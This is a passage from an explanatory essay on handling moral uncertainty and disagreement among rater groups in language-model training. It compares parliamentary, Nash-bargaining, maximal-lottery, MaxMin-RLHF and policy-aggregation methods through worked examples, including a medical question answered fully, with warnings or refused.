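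These are early results from 2021, with tiny networks and one training run per experiment. Nash voting was often unstable, and for unstable runs Ecoffet and Lehman showed the plot they judged most representative. MO-GRPO and GDPO, which train language models, also add up normalized scores, so a different form of variance voting has since had larger tests. But both methods normalize within each prompt, so they lose the sensitivity to stakes that made variance voting attractive.

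### A parliament of theories

Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, and called the idea a kind of metaphor. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) specifies that the delegates negotiate before they vote and believe that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. Even a large majority therefore has a reason to offer concessions to a small minority.

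In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence in a theory that favours the pork pie, 30% in one that favours linguine with clams, 10% in one that favours lentil curry, and 20% in one that forbids only pork. The linguine is most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord still expect the parliament to settle on the curry because no delegate strongly objects to it, though they can't derive this formally.

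The lottery is a pretence, and the option with the most votes wins. Ecoffet and Lehman show why a real lottery would be dangerous. If a theory with 0.1% credence favours shutting down the internet forever, an agent that holds a lottery at every step will eventually do it. A language model that answers millions of questions would have the same problem.

In the medical example, U has 60 delegates, V has 30 and W has 10. If they all vote for their favourites, the lottery gives the full answer (A) a 60% chance, the answer with warnings (B) 30% and the refusal (C) 10%. The expected scores are 1.4 for U, 0.2 for V and −42 for W. An even chance of A or B would raise these to 1.5, 0.5 and −40, so all three groups would accept that deal. They would also accept many other deals, and the parliament's rules don't determine which one they reach.

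Making W's scores more extreme doesn't give it more delegates, so the parliament resists fanaticism. Like majority voting, though, it can choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Newberry and Ord add that if the parliament decides each question separately, it may make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than some other series. Deciding all the questions together would avoid this but would be impossibly complicated.

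### Bargaining over a disagreement point

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the informal negotiation with a formula from economics, the Nash bargaining solution. It starts from a disagreement point, which is what each member gets if they reach no agreement. Let dᵢ be member i's score at that point, wᵢ its weight, and uᵢ its expected score from a policy. The solution is the policy with the highest

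Π (uᵢ − dᵢ)^wᵢ

among those that leave no member below its disagreement score. Multiplying all of a member's scores by ten multiplies the product for every policy by the same factor, and an added constant cancels in the subtraction. The rule therefore requires neither comparable units nor comparable levels. If a rater's noise divides all their score differences by the same number, that cancels too. Splitting a member into two copies that share its weight also changes nothing.

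Everything now depends on the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that moral theories don't really bargain, so there may be no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. They consider several candidates, including doing nothing, each theory's worst available score, and a lottery in which each theory gets its favourite option with a probability equal to its credence. In the medical example, the choice can produce almost any result:

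| What happens without agreement | Solution |
|---|---|
| The model always refuses | 100% C |
| The model picks one of the three responses at random | 92% B, 8% A |
| Each member gets its favourite with a probability equal to its weight | 52% A, 48% B |
| Each member gets its worst score | 85% B, 15% A |

In the first row, W loses from any change, so the refusal remains. In the second row, the point is 0.67 for U, 0 for V and −26.7 for W. Always giving B benefits all three, and adding a small chance of A gives U more than it takes from V and W.

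The result in the last row depends on irrelevant alternatives. Adding response D, the dangerous dose that all three members rank last, lowers every member's worst score and raises A's share from 15% to 59%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest leaving out any option that another option beats on every theory when computing the worst scores, which would exclude D. With a fixed disagreement point, adding options that the solution doesn't use never changes the result.

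Bargaining also works badly one decision at a time. Jenny, in one of their examples, has equal credence in two theories and faces two choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give money to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. The first theory cares mostly about the money and the second mostly about the killing:

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
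| Reduce extinction risk | 10 and −10 | 9 and 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9 and −9 | −10 and 10 |

If Jenny treats the choices separately, the bargaining solution is to flip a coin for each, which gives both theories an expected score of 0. Both score 9 if she treats the choices together, because the solution then follows each theory on the choice that matters more under that theory. An RLHF method that bargained over each prompt separately would miss the same kind of gain, because it couldn't give a safety model less influence on a question about punctuation in return for more on a question about overdoses.

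Another objection to Nash bargaining concerns lotteries. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe splitting donations among charities in proportion to one's credences as intuitively attractive. Such a split can be optimal under Nash bargaining, but so can a weighted coin toss that sends all the money to one charity. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would accept the coin toss, and they tentatively conclude that at least one version of MEC is better overall than Nash bargaining. For a language model, the corresponding choice is between giving every user a balanced answer and giving different users opposite answers.

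### The base model as the disagreement point

RLHF has a natural disagreement point that moral uncertainty lacks. If no change to the base model would raise every member's average score, the developer can leave the model as it is. Each member's average score for the base model's responses is easy to measure, and training already penalizes departures from that model.

This favours the status quo. The second row of the table is the solution when the base model gives all three responses equally often. If the base model instead refuses 90% of the time and gives A and B 5% each, the solution is to refuse 81% of the time and answer with warnings 19% of the time. W's bargaining position is strong only because an earlier stage of training made the base model refuse so often.

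Nash bargaining also gives every member, whatever its weight, a veto over outcomes that leave it below the disagreement point. Suppose the base model gives the three responses equally often, W's weight is one in a million, and U and V share the rest two to one. Without W, the solution would give A 56% of the time. With W, A's share can't exceed 17%, because a larger share would leave W worse off than under the base model. The rule stops W from gaining influence through the scale of its scores, but W can still decide the outcome with almost no weight. This veto may be welcome when the members represent groups of raters, since training can't leave any group worse off by its own standards. It is harder to defend in a seed ensemble, where a single faulty model could block an improvement.

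In training, maximizing the logarithm of the product amounts to maximizing a weighted sum in which member i's current weight is wᵢ / (uᵢ − dᵢ), so members that have gained little so far tend to count most. Before any member has gained anything, these weights are infinite, so a developer would need another way to begin. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a simpler objective, the product of the members' expected returns without subtracting dᵢ. This treats a score of zero as the disagreement point, but Bradley-Terry scores have no meaningful zero.

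### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Maximal lotteries use only the share of raters who prefer one response to another. Suppose two players each pick a response, possibly at random, and the player whose response more raters prefer wins. A maximal lottery is a way of picking that no opponent can beat on average. If one response beats every other by majority, the lottery always picks it.

In the medical example, that response is still the full answer after the developer adds B′, the copy of B with a typing error. Halpern and colleagues confirm that exact copies never affect maximal lotteries, although near-copies can.

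The lottery chooses at random only when no response beats or ties with all the others. Suppose 40% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, another 40% rank them B, C, A, and 20% rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 20 percentage points, B beats C by 60, and C beats A by 20. The lottery picks each response with probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so A has a 60% chance and B and C have 20% each. The Borda rule would choose B.

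*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues for maximal lotteries because standard RLHF can return a response other than the one most people prefer. In its controlled experiments, training that imitates maximal lotteries followed the majority, handled cycles and resisted irrelevant alternatives. But when 51% of raters rank three responses x, y, z and 49% rank them y, z, x, the lottery always gives x, which nearly half the raters like least, while the Borda rule gives the compromise, y. Maximal lotteries remove fanaticism and swamping but let a bare majority decide everything, however weak its preferences. Even so, they give the best possible worst-case guarantee of welfare when each rater supplies a single comparison.

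Nobody can list all the responses a language model might give, so developers need a way to approach the lottery through training. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which reads two responses together and predicts how many people prefer the first. Training then looks for a policy that holds its own against any other policy. With a KL penalty of strength τ on each side, the game's single equilibrium, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes, satisfies

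π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(P(y beats π*) / τ)

where P(y beats π*) is the probability that a random rater prefers y to a response drawn from π*. This is the RLHF solution with a win rate in place of the reward. Win rates are bounded, so no group can dominate through extreme scores. The win rate is also a kind of Borda score, but the opponents are the trained model's own responses instead of whatever an earlier model produced for annotation.

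In the medical example, with τ = 0.1 and a base model that gives the three responses equally often, the equilibrium is 72% A, 27% B and 1% C. B would not appear in the equilibrium without the penalty. The original method approaches the equilibrium by repeatedly improving the policy against a blend of itself and the base model, and the policy's distance from the equilibrium provably shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T steps. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same idea to image generators.

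### Serving the worst-off group

In MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues protect minorities directly by maximizing the lowest expected reward of any group, less a KL penalty. At each step, the algorithm finds the group whose reward model gives the current language model the lowest expected score and makes one PPO update for that group. Unlike the worst-case rule for single responses, this objective allows a group to do badly on one prompt if it does well on others.

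If developers don't know which raters belong together, the method starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its assigned raters' choices, and repeats the assignment and retraining. In an experiment with 60 simulated raters in two equal groups, it had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds.

Chakraborty and colleagues first measured how badly a single reward model serves a minority. With equal groups, it predicted the two groups' preferences with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group was ten times larger, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Tulu2-7B, and used GPT-4 to judge how often its responses beat those of the original model by each group's standards:

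| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Single reward model, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward model, first group ten times larger | 55.1% | 45.1% |

The fairest comparison is with the second row, because MaxMin-RLHF also learned from equal groups. MaxMin-RLHF did better for both groups, though the test used only 50 prompts and GPT-4 in place of people. On the two other datasets, it also beat the equal-groups baseline for both groups, by 0.8 to 2.9 percentage points.

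Like the worst-case rule, this method needs comparable levels. In the medical example, the policy with the highest minimum score refuses 95% of the time and answers with warnings 5% of the time. All three members score this policy at about −0.9. If 30 were added to W's scores, the chosen policy would always answer with warnings. Averaging over prompts leaves one unknown constant per group instead of one per prompt, but somebody still has to set it. A developer could remove the constants by measuring each group's gain over the base model. The rule would then compare the sizes of gains, so it would need comparable units.

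MaxMin-RLHF prevents a majority from outvoting everyone else, but it ignores the sizes of the groups, so it is open to the same kind of fanaticism as the worst-case rule. A tiny group that is nearly impossible to please could remain the worst-off throughout training and determine every update, even if each one barely helps it and makes the others much worse off.

*MPO* (2025) notes that maximizing the lowest reward is equivalent to training on a weighted sum with the weights least favourable to the policy. In the medical example, these weights give W about 9%, close to its original 10%, and divide the rest between U and V in any proportion. *MPO* also describes maximizing the lowest reward as unstable and resource-intensive, because it requires balancing competing objectives and training several reward models. It proposes mixing trained policies instead.

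### Ranking whole policies

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) design aggregation rules whose results don't depend on the scale of rewards. The agents share an environment but have different reward functions. As with Bradley-Terry scores, nobody can recover the true scale of these rewards from the agents' choices.

Alamdari and colleagues therefore let agents rank policies. There are infinitely many policies, so they represent each one by how often it takes each action in each situation. Together, the policies form a geometric shape, and an agent's rank for a policy is the share of the shape's volume made up of policies the agent likes less. One rule, max-quantile fairness, picks a policy whose lowest rank among the agents is as high as possible. They prove that some policy always gives every agent a rank of at least 1/e, or about 37%. They also adapt the Borda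 rule by adding up the agents' ranks. Choosing the policy that is best for the most agents is computationally hard, even approximately.

In the medical example, the policies are all mixtures of the three responses. U and W score always giving B, the answer with warnings, above 67% of the mixtures, and V scores it above all of them. No other mixture has a higher lowest rank, so max-quantile fairness picks B, and multiplying W's scores by any positive number doesn't change this. But the rule ignores weights, so it would still pick B if W represented one person in a thousand. Adding up the ranks with the original weights instead gives a mixture of 53% B and 47% A.

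The experiments simulated agents who monitor five warehouses, one at a time, and disagree about which are valuable. The experimenters deliberately gave the agents different reward scales. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is zero when everyone does equally well:

| Rule | Five agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Highest minimum reward | 0.29 | 0.21 |
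| Borda | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Max-quantile fairness | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Maximizing the total nearly ignored one agent. The comparison somewhat favours the new rules, because it rescaled every agent's results to run from 0 to 1, as if the differences in scale were meaningless. If those differences had reflected how much each agent really stood to lose, maximizing the total might have been the better goal.

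The method would be hard to apply to a language model. The warehouses have only 243 possible states, and the experimenters sampled 500,000 random policies to estimate the ranks. Nearly all possible policies for a language model produce gibberish, so every group would rank any coherent model near 100%, and the ranks would barely distinguish one coherent model from another. A developer could instead compare the model's responses with the base model's. Each group's rank would then be a win rate, and adding up the win rates would be the Borda rule again, so the result would depend on which responses the base model produces.
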